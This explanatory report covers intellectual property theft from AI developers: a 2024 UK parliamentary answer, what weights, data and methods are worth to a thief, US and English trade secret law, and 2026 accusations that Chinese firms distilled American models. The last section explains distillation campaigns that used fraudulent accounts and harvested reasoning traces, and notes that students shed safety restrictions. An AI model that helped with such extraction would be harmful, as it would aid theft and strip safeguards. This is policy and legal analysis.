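# Intellectual property theft as a risk to AI development: how it is assessed and what governments monitor

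## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how governments came to be asked about it

Intellectual property (IP) theft from AI developers is the unlawful taking of secrets that their products depend on: the finished AI model, the data it was trained on, and the know-how used to build it. A competitor or foreign state that obtains these can skip years of work. Because thieves hide what they do and the companies may not notice, a government that wants to know how much such theft threatens AI development has to infer the answer from incomplete evidence.

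On 25 November 2024, Graeme Downie, a member of the British House of Commons, submitted a written question, which MPs use to get information from government departments. It asked the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology whether he had assessed what IP theft might do to AI innovation. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, replied on 3 December. The official entry, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the exchange as number 16026. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on a site that republishes such answers, has the full text.

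In a two-sentence reply, Clark praised Britain's IP system as one of the best in the world and noted that innovators can go to court when somebody infringes their rights. Clark added that the government was "not aware of widespread concerns" about what such theft might do to AI companies, and invited anyone who knew of a case to report it.

Downie had asked whether an assessment existed, and Clark never quite said. The reply has no estimate of how many thefts occur or what they cost, no method for finding out, and no definition of IP theft. What it does have is a statement about awareness, and awareness depends on victims noticing a loss and then telling somebody. (Whether a quiet inbox is good evidence of a low risk is a separate problem.)

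Downie seems to have been worried about China. In April 2025, as chair of a group called the Coalition on Secure Technology, the MP co-signed the foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's *China science and technology advancing geopolitical aims* (2025), which argues that Britain must protect its scientific and technological assets in a long competition with Beijing. That same month, Clark answered a question about Chinese companies stealing from British aviation firms. According to Parallel Parliament's *Aircraft* (2025), Clark wrote that the government takes global IP crime seriously and works with other governments, industry and law enforcement to tackle it. The tone was firmer than in the reply to Downie, but that may reflect the questions, since Downie had asked for an assessment while the aviation question named a culprit and asked for action. Alarm about IP theft in general was easy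 to find. The defence think tank RUSI, in *A Dual Approach to Tackling IP Theft and IP Loss*, called the threat to British businesses and national security "huge" and gave an example from chip-making.

The government already knew that AI companies hold things worth stealing. In October 2023, days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a policy paper on what the leading companies should be doing, which lists securing "model weights" among the key underpinnings of a safe AI system. It also asked the companies about this directly. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covers nine areas, including the security of weights. Two months after Clark's reply, the UK Government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Under the code, developers should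 protect confidential training data and model weights proportionately, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary in *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

Official guidance on protecting these assets therefore existed both before and after the answer to Downie's question, but the answer did not estimate how often anyone tries to steal them. In May 2026 another question from an MP asked about threats to British AI systems, but it concerned sabotage, such as the poisoning of training data. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied with a list of research, standards and training workshops, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and theft did not come up. Downie's question would also now have to be sent elsewhere. By September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026),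 was writing to Narayan as AI minister in the Cabinet Office and in a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### How a model is made

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is built, stage by stage, which helps show what a thief might want. The models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and engineers do not write these numbers by hand.

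The developer first collects an immense body of text, images, code and other material, then cleans it, removes duplicates and filters out unwanted content. In pre-training, the network processes this data, and whenever it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as a product. In post-training, the developer refines it with smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and with feedback. People judge which of its outputs are better, or a program checks whether a piece of mathematics or code is right, and the algorithm adjusts the weights again. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

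An AI developer has three kinds of assets that can be stolen. *Model weights* are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training. *Training data* is everything the model learned from, including human judgements. *Training methods* are the algorithms, settings and engineering know-how used to turn the data into good weights, and developers leave much of this unpublished. All three are most valuable when they belong to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models in existence at the time.

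### What a thief gains

Someone who copies a model's weights has most of what they need to run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they condense all its spending on data, chips and research into one set of files. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, or about 750 words. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At RAND's price, the GPT-4 training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Those models are old and prices have changed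 since, but stolen weights are valuable because using a model costs so much less than making one. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a transfer of that size is easier to spot or block than the leak of an idea. Stolen weights also don't improve when the developer releases its next model.

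Someone who steals training data avoids the work of gathering and cleaning it, but still has to pay for the training. RAND thought data less promising to guard, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers who can also sell it to others. That reasoning applies less well to data made to order. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce material for post-training, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By September 2025 its revenue was running at $500 million a year, five times the rate of six months before, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Spending on that scale suggests that developers could not simply download equivalent data.

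Some developers also argue in court that their data is secret. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that its datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted by Bloomberg Government in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to halt the law, as Claims Journal reported in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, found these so general that they weaken the claim that complying must reveal anything valuable. Chatbots are widely known to learn from the web, so any secret would lie in which sources a developer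 used, in what proportions, and how it filtered them.

That kind of detail is already partly about method, and stealing methods lets a thief skip some of the research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, defines the asset as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes network designs, ways of cleaning data at scale, post-training techniques and ways of running a finished model cheaply. It excludes raw datasets, model weights and anything already public. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

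Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs, to illustrate how a stolen method differs from a stolen model. Somebody who had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards far more usable. A method is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although the thief could still sell it to somebody better equipped. Methods are also hard to secure because they exist in code, in documents and in the heads of staff, and some of the most important are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

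Denain and Wu (2026) offer a rough guide to how much a stolen method would save. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, they estimated how much of three companies' research spending on computing power went into the final training runs of released models. The share was about 10% of $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and about 23% and 12% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating artificial data and models that were never released. A competitor who already knew what worked could skip a good part of that spending.

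The remaining 77% to 90% is an upper limit on the saving, since even a well-informed thief would have to run some experiments and generate some data. Ideas also spread lawfully, through publications and rumour. Denain and Wu tested the prediction that companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies.

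The three assets overlap. Somebody who takes the weights can work out some of the methods from them, and a break-in at a data supplier may expose its clients' labelling instructions along with the data. A developer can also copy a model's abilities without taking any file, by training another model on its outputs. This is called *distillation*, and people disagree about whether it is theft.

### Two meanings of "IP theft"

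Anyone who searches for "AI" and "IP theft" will mostly find accusations that AI developers steal other people's work. In January 2026 an MP told the Commons that "intellectual property is being stolen every day", according to the official record reproduced by Westminster Brief. The MP meant the songs, recordings and other creative work that AI companies scrape to train their models. Elton John made the same complaint to the BBC, saying that letting AI firms train on copyright works would amount to "theft on the highest scale", a remark repeated in Computer Weekly's *Putting a price on the value of IP*. A company accused of this can easily also be a victim of the kind of theft Downie asked about, in which the developer's own intellectual property is stolen.

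Parliament's records use the same heading, "Artificial Intelligence: Intellectual Property", for questions about IP theft from AI developers and questions about IP infringement by them, so the two are easy to confuse. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that in June 2023 an MP asked under that heading for a recent estimate of infringement by AI developers, and the minister Paul Scully replied that there was none. His answer does not show whether anyone had measured theft from AI companies. In January 2025 Clark answered another question under the heading, about the effect of AI on IP rights, which is nearly the reverse of Downie's question (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

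The government has addressed copyright much more thoroughly than Downie's question, which received a two-sentence answer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to assess copyright, and in March 2026 ministers published a full report and impact assessment, announced in UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026).

Downie asked about the effect of theft from AI developers on innovation, and a proper answer would take several steps, each depending on the one before. An official would first have to define theft, because including distillation would greatly change the count. The official would then count the known cases, using court files, company disclosures, intelligence, surveys and whatever victims choose to report, and allow for cases that nobody detected or disclosed. The official would next have to value what the thieves took, which for a method may depend more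 on who has it now than on what it cost to develop. Only then could anyone judge whether developers invest less, publish less or move more slowly because of theft.

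## Deciding which acts count as theft

Lawyers usually call the theft of information *misappropriation*, which means unlawfully acquiring, using or disclosing someone else's trade secret. The term covers most of what people mean when they say a competitor stole an AI model, but countries treat it very differently. In the United States, taking a trade secret for commercial gain can be a federal crime. In England, the victim would normally have to sue, and a prosecution for theft would probably fail.

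### What makes information a trade secret

The basic test comes from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Trade Secrets* (2015), it was the first international treaty to protect trade secrets explicitly. Article 39, which appears in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement 3*, sets three conditions:

1. The information is secret, meaning that people who normally work with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it.
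2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The EU adopted the same conditions in *Directive (EU) 2016/943*. Britain, then still a member, copied them into its Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018.

Under the first condition, information can be secret in its "precise configuration and assembly" even if every component is public. WIPO makes the same point in its guide to trade secrets. A developer's unpublished selection and mixture of public web pages may therefore qualify. xAI's lawsuit in California concerns this kind of secret.

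The third condition makes the victim's security part of the definition. It comes from model legislation that Americans drafted in the 1970s. The treaty doesn't list what counts as reasonable. A developer that restricts access to its weights, logs who opens them and has its staff sign confidentiality agreements should meet the condition. If a start-up left its weights on an unprotected server, they might not legally be a trade secret. An official who counted only thefts of trade secrets in this strict sense would therefore miss some of the easiest thefts.

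Some ways of learning a trade secret are lawful. TRIPS targets conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which a footnote defines to include breach of contract, breach of confidence and persuading someone else to commit either. The footnote also covers third parties who acquire the information and knew of such conduct, or were grossly negligent in not knowing. A company that hires a competitor's engineer and doesn't ask about the files on the engineer's laptop could be liable on that basis.

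Under the British regulations, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if it amounts to a *breach of confidence*, a wrong that English judges had already developed over many years. It consists, roughly, of misusing information one knows to be confidential. The patent attorneys Mewburn Ellis explain in *Understanding Europe's trade secret rules* that the government added the regulations to fill gaps between that case law and the directive.

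### The American offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two US federal crimes for taking trade secrets, both in chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code.

Section 1831 covers economic espionage. The offender must know or intend that the act will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which includes any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or dominates. An individual can face up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

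Section 1832 covers ordinary commercial theft and does not require a foreign government's involvement. The prosecutor must prove that the offender intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement that a commercial AI model would easily meet. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

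Both sections cover many acts, including copying, downloading, uploading, emailing or photographing a secret without authorisation, and knowingly buying a stolen one. They also cover attempts and conspiracies. A tally of American prosecutions may therefore include failed plots, and anyone measuring how much AI technology thieves obtained would have to exclude them.

A court can fine a company that steals a trade secret up to three times what the secret is worth to the company, including the research and design costs it avoided. For a stolen training method, those would include the cost of the failed experiments that the company never had to run.

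Under Section 1839, a trade secret can be almost any financial, scientific, technical or engineering information, including methods, techniques, processes, programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. "Improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

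The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets owners sue in federal court. An owner who wins can recover its own loss plus any further profit the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order property seized without warning the other side, to stop a secret from spreading. The owner has to prove less than a prosecutor would, because it is enough that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the secret was obtained by improper means. Civil claims can therefore include real thefts that no prosecutor could take to trial, as well as accusations that turn out to be wrong.

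### Why English law doesn't treat information as stolen property

Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief dishonestly takes property that belongs to somebody else, intending to deprive them of it permanently. The Act's definition of property includes "other intangible property", but English judges decided in a case about an exam that this does not cover secret information.

In the 1970s a civil engineering student at Liverpool University got hold of a forthcoming exam paper, read it and put it back. He had never intended to keep the paper, so prosecutors couldn't easily accuse him of stealing it and instead charged him with stealing the information in the questions. A magistrate threw the case out, and in October 1978 the High Court agreed that he hadn't committed theft. Lawyers know the decision as *Oxford v Moss* and usually date it to 1979, when it was published. One of the judges remarked that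 a layman would call the student's conduct cheating, according to a newspaper report, *Exam. 'preview’ not criminal* (Papers Past, 1978). According to *Stop thief*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes, the ruling means that somebody who takes confidential business information from a computer might look like a thief, but the Theft Act doesn't cover the information.

The judges in 1978 gave few reasons. The Court of Appeal gave fuller ones in January 2026 in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a case about the online game Old School Runescape. Prosecutors allege that Lakeman, who worked for the game's developer, got into 68 players' accounts and sold about 705 billion of their virtual gold pieces for £543,123. The court held that the gold pieces could be property under the Theft Act. The law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had refused permission to appeal.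 Lakeman has pleaded not guilty, and the case is due before the Crown Court in September 2026, the Law Gazette reported.

The Court of Appeal gave two reasons why knowledge can't be stolen, to explain why gold pieces differ from exam questions. Knowledge exists in people's heads, independently of any document that records it, and a person who passes it on still has it. Gold pieces exist outside anybody's head, and a player who loses them can no longer spend them. Economists call such things *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's.

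Model weights do not fit clearly into either category. Nobody could memorise billions of numbers, so weights are hardly "knowledge" in the court's sense. But they are easy to copy, and a developer whose weights are copied can still run the model as before. The Court of Appeal treated the data behind the gold pieces as non-rivalrous for this reason, and said that any value it had as data lay in intellectual property protection.

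A prosecutor could try to get round this. The same judgment starts from the idea that property covers anything people would ordinarily describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason to exclude it, and people certainly talk about stolen weights. In 2015 New Zealand's Supreme Court held that digital video files were property under a computer crime statute. The English judges found that decision unhelpful, though, and saw some force in academic criticism of it. They also observed that *Oxford v Moss* didn't bind them, so a higher court could still reconsider the rule. But the reasoning in *Lakeman* makes it unlikely that copying weights is theft. (Walking out with the hard drive that holds them is theft, of a hard drive.)

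The judges doubted whether even copyright could be stolen under the Act, because Parliament has created separate offences for infringing it. If Graeme Downie had meant "IP theft" in its strict English legal sense when he asked his question, the correct number of cases might have been close to zero, however many secrets had been taken.

### What British victims and prosecutors use instead

The usual remedy is a civil claim for breach of confidence, often together with one for breach of contract against an employee, supplier or business partner who promised to keep a secret. A court can order the defendant to stop using the information and destroy files that contain it. The 2018 regulations also allow orders against "infringing goods", meaning goods whose design, functioning or production benefits significantly from a stolen secret. A model trained with a stolen method seems to fit this definition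 well, but a court would have to decide whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as "goods".

Criminal law applies when the taking involves some other offence. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain unauthorised access to material on a computer, and a more serious one to do so intending to commit certain further crimes. In *Lakeman* the further crime was theft of the gold pieces. If a defendant had copied weights, the prosecutor might be unable to rely on theft and have to prove either a different further crime or unauthorised access alone. The Act is also harder to apply to insiders than outsiders, because an engineer whose job includes opening the weights can argue that the access was authorised, even if taking a copy home wasn't.

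In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, proposed making it a crime to use or disclose another person's trade secret without consent. Parliament eventually created a narrower offence in section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023*. It covers anybody who obtains, copies, records, keeps or discloses a trade secret without authorisation, if they know or ought reasonably to know that they lack it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. In the first example in the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) to the Act, an employee hands over a secret about sensitive AI technology that only a few colleagues know, at the request of somebody working for a foreign power, and both people commit the offence.

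The offence applies only if the person meets the *foreign power condition* in section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*. They can do so by acting for or on behalf of a foreign power, for instance because that power instigated, directed or funded the conduct, if they know or have reason to know this. The link can be indirect and run through one or more companies. They can also meet the condition by intending to benefit a foreign power, even without any contact with it, and the prosecutor needn't prove which power. An engineer who takes secrets to a private competitor, at home or abroad, with no foreign power involved, does not commit this offence. In the United States the same engineer could face ten years in prison under section 1832.

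The British offence is wider than the civil law because it can cover a secret that its holder failed to protect. The secret must be something that one could reasonably expect its holder to protect, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures". A foreign agent who took a young AI company's model could therefore go to prison even if the company would lose a civil claim because it never took reasonable steps to protect the model.

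British cases are hard to count because similar acts are recorded under different labels, or not recorded at all. Suppose five engineers at five London companies each copy the weights of a model. The first sends them to a foreign intelligence service and is prosecuted under the *National Security Act 2023*. The second used a colleague's password and is prosecuted for computer misuse. The third joins a competitor and is sued in the High Court for breach of confidence. The fourth took a company laptop, and the police record the theft of a laptop. The fifth returns the files after a letter from the company's lawyers, and nobody outside the two sides hears of it. AI appears in none of these labels, and an official searching for theft of intellectual property would not find all five cases.

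One incident can also appear several times. The indictment in *Lakeman* has one count of computer misuse, one of theft and three of money laundering, all arising from the same alleged scheme. Civil cases may be difficult to recognise because the 2018 regulations let judges close hearings and remove secrets from published judgments. They may also be filed years after the theft. In England a victim has six years to sue, counted from when the infringement has stopped and the victim knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, enough to bring a claim. A theft in 2024 might first appear in court records well into the 2030s.

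### Which rights protect which assets

Trade secret law can protect everything an AI developer keeps confidential, and for most purposes it is the protection that matters. Other rights protect some of the same material, and some of them still apply if the secret gets out.

| Asset | Trade secret | Copyright | Patent | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, while they stay secret | Unsettled | Possibly, through a patent on the training process | Contracts with people who receive them |
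| Training data | Yes, including the choice and mixture of public material | In individual works, and in a creative selection or arrangement | No | Database right in Britain and the EU; contracts with suppliers |
| Training methods | Yes | No, except for the wording of documents | Possibly, but the developer must publish the method | Contracts with staff |
| Code | Yes | Yes | For some inventions that it carries out | Software licences |

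Code is the easiest case. Article 10 of the TRIPS agreement requires countries to protect computer programs as literary works, in both source code and object code. But copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Someone who reads a competitor's training code and writes a new program that does the same thing may not have infringed copyright, though they may well have misappropriated a trade secret.

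*Trade Secrets*, from the legal reference site IPPT, explains that the developer of a manufacturing process has to choose between secrecy and a patent. The same choice applies to a training method. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time, but the application must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Once that description is public, a competitor who uses the method without permission is infringing a patent, not stealing a secret. The owner may never find out, because the competitor trains its models inside its own data centre. In some circumstances, TRIPS eases the burden of proof by presuming that an identical product came from the patented process. This would rarely help an AI developer, since two companies are unlikely to end up with identical models. The difficulty of detecting and proving infringement helps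 explain why developers keep so many methods unpublished.

A developer may own some of its training data, while other people own the copyright in much of the rest. TRIPS also protects a compilation if the selection or arrangement of its contents is an intellectual creation, but this protection doesn't cover the contents. A list of sources that an expert picked by hand is more likely to qualify than a dataset made by downloading everything available.

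Britain and the EU have a separate *database right* for people who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. In a 2004 case about horse-racing information, the European Court of Justice ruled that money spent on creating the data doesn't count towards that investment. A developer that gathered and cleaned existing web pages may therefore have a better claim than one that paid doctors and lawyers to write new examples, even though a thief would probably prefer the new examples.

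#### Copyright in weights

Nobody has settled whether copyright covers model weights. Under TRIPS, one could argue that weights are protected as part of a computer program, since a computer can't produce the model's answers without them. An opponent could reply that weights are only numbers that a program reads, and that Article 9 excludes "mathematical concepts as such" from copyright. But that exclusion may not cover weights, because a particular file of a trillion numbers isn't really a concept.

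The second argument is that the weights are a compilation of data. The obstacle is that an algorithm set the numbers, so no person selected or arranged them. In March 2025 an American federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The applicant in that case had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so an AI developer could still argue that its engineers authored the weights. It would have to show that the weights reflect those engineers' creative choices.

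British law may protect the developer better. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that paid for and organised a training run seems to qualify. It would still have to persuade a court that a file of weights is an original literary work, which is harder.

While model weights stay secret, the developer usually doesn't need to know whether copyright covers them. Copyright would matter most after a leak. Trade secret protection ends once the weights are widely known in the industry, but copyright, if it applies, would let the developer pursue people who copied them later.

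### Applying the test to hard cases

For counting cases, the American idea of misappropriation is more useful than the English idea of theft. An act then counts, whatever a prosecutor or judge called it, if somebody acquires, uses or discloses an AI developer's trade secret without consent, by improper means or in breach of a duty to keep it secret. Attempts should be counted separately, as should cases where the developer protected its secrets too poorly to satisfy the civil test.

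*An engineer copies files before joining a competitor.* This counts as theft from the moment of the unauthorised copying, even if the engineer never opens the files again. In America it may be a crime under section 1832 if the prosecutor can prove the intent. In England it is likely to be a breach of contract and of confidence, and the *Explanatory Notes* treat keeping information after leaving a job, in breach of the employment terms, as unauthorised conduct under the 2023 Act. The new employer has also misappropriated the secret if the employer used it and knew, or had reason to know, where it came from. If the employer neither knew nor had reason to know, the engineer's copying is still theft, but the employer has done nothing unlawful so far.

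*An engineer takes only what they remember.* American law protects information "whether or how stored", so memorising a secret doesn't make it free to use. A researcher who recalls the exact settings of an unpublished training run and recites them to a new employer may have misappropriated them. But people are also entitled to use their general skill and experience, and much of what a good AI researcher knows is a feeling for which experiments are worth trying. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let judges stop people from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". In a related point, the Court of Appeal said that a person's accumulated knowledge of a field could not be called their property. An official should count such a case only if the victim can identify a specific secret. Many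 real losses will fail that test because a conversation leaves no download log to show what was taken.

*A licensed tester leaks the weights.* The tester obtained the weights lawfully, so only the disclosure can be wrongful. It counts as theft if the tester had a duty to keep the weights secret. Whether it is also a crime depends on the tester's motive. Somebody who posts weights online because they believe AI should be free for everyone may not intend anyone to benefit economically, as section 1832 requires, and may not intend to help a foreign power either. People who download the files knowing about the breach are in a similar position to the tester, but this becomes harder to argue as copies spread, because at some point the weights are no longer secret. A developer that had given copies to thousands of testers with few checks might also struggle to show that it took reasonable steps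 to protect them.

*Hackers break into a data supplier.* If hackers take secret training instructions from a supplier such as Mercor, its clients can be victims even though nobody touched their own systems. British law gives the claim to anybody who lawfully controls the secret, and the American definition of an owner includes licensees, so several companies may have a claim over one file. It makes sense to count one incident and list the victims separately. If the hackers wanted personal data to hold to ransom and took the training instructions by accident, they have clearly committed a computer crime, but it isn't clear that they meant to exploit a trade secret. Such an incident should go into the count provisionally, until somebody finds out whether a competitor received the instructions.

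An engineer who believes that a model breaks the law might give confidential documents about it to a federal official. American law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. Giving the documents to the official on those terms doesn't count as theft, even if the company calls it that, but sending them to a competitor would.

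A developer that releases its model weights for anyone to download gives up secrecy in them, so copying them can't be trade secret misappropriation. Someone who ignores the licence may be in breach of contract, and may have infringed copyright if copyright protects the weights. The training data and methods can remain secret after the release, so an employee who leaks them can still commit misappropriation.

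If a competitor downloads a developer's published weights and infers from them something about how the developer trained the model, that is reverse engineering, which American law does not treat as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. *Directive (EU) 2016/943* similarly allows people to acquire a secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a publicly available product. Such study is not theft, even if it deprives the developer of an advantage worth millions. The answer is less certain if the competitor first agreed to terms that forbid this kind of study, as customers of AI companies often do when they open an account.

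## Deciding whether copying a model through its answers counts

A company can copy much of what a competitor's AI model does without accessing its files. In a process called distillation, it asks the model a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Since February 2026, American companies, and then the American government, have accused Chinese developers of doing this on an enormous scale. Whether officials include distillation affects their count of thefts more than any other choice about definitions.

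### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that gives the answers the *teacher* and the model that learns from them the *student*. The student reads a question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. For each token in the teacher's answer, an algorithm sets a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that token. If the student gave it a 90% chance, the penalty is about 0.1 and the student's weights hardly change. If the student gave it 10%, the penalty is about 2.3 and the weights change more, which makes the same token more likely next time. After enough answers, the student responds much as the teacher would, even to questions nobody asked the teacher.

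A teacher can also write practice problems or mark the student's own attempts, which saves paying people to do it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against a marking guide. The most valuable material is often the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes out before its final answer, because a student can learn more from it than from the answer alone. Developers therefore often hide the trace from customers or show only a summary.

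A student model trained on a teacher's answers doesn't receive the teacher's weights. It has its own, and it can differ from the teacher in size and architecture. The student's developer also doesn't receive the teacher's training data or learn how engineers built the teacher, though reasoning traces may give some hints. The developer therefore still needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from.

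The student model mostly learns what the questions draw out of the teacher, but it can gain other abilities too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions experiments in which distillation helped a student towards dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either. The student did not pick up the teacher's restrictions on harmful uses.

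Training one model on another's answers is routine when the owner permits it. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They can do this better than an outsider because they can train the smaller model on the larger model's full list of probabilities for each token, while a customer usually sees only the text. Some developers also publish models under licences that let anyone train on the answers.

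Anthropic and OpenAI both object to distillation when it is done without permission, but they define it differently. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. A small company that openly trained a model on ChatGPT's answers, against OpenAI's terms, could fall under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

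### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it warned members of the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek still seemed to be trying to distil leading American models, according to Defense One (2026). Just Security reported that OpenAI also claimed in the same disclosure that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the answers of American models automatically.

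On 23 February Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. (An exchange is roughly one request and the model's reply.) Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

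Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, partly by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own systems, and that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax evidence is the most telling. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they seldom move so much traffic so quickly.

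The records behind these statements remain private, and Anthropic had a policy interest in making them. It supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Fast progress by Chinese developers looks like a sign that the limits don't work, but Anthropic argued that the progress depends in significant part on copying. This interest is a reason to want to see the records, but it hardly suggests that the company made up 16 million exchanges.

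Two months later, on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, sent federal departments a memorandum numbered NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Kratsios blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memorandum named no company. Kratsios wrote that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported, but that they don't reproduce everything the originals can do.

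That second point comes from Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which also shows how easily the accusation can be exaggerated when it is repeated. The article said foreigners were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. Kratsios, in the passage that Lawfare quoted, described people opening accounts and getting models to reveal more than they should. A reader of the newspaper might well have concluded that someone had taken the weights. Congress was already using the word "theft", as a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

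In June Anthropic accused a much larger company, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic said that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

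In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, to build its own Kimi K3. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot said on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol but beat the other models in its tests. One would expect performance this close to Fable 5 from successful distillation, but also from a competent competitor that had not copied it.

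The most detailed official accusation followed on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA (America's civilian cyber defence agency) and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and listed warning signs for American developers. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

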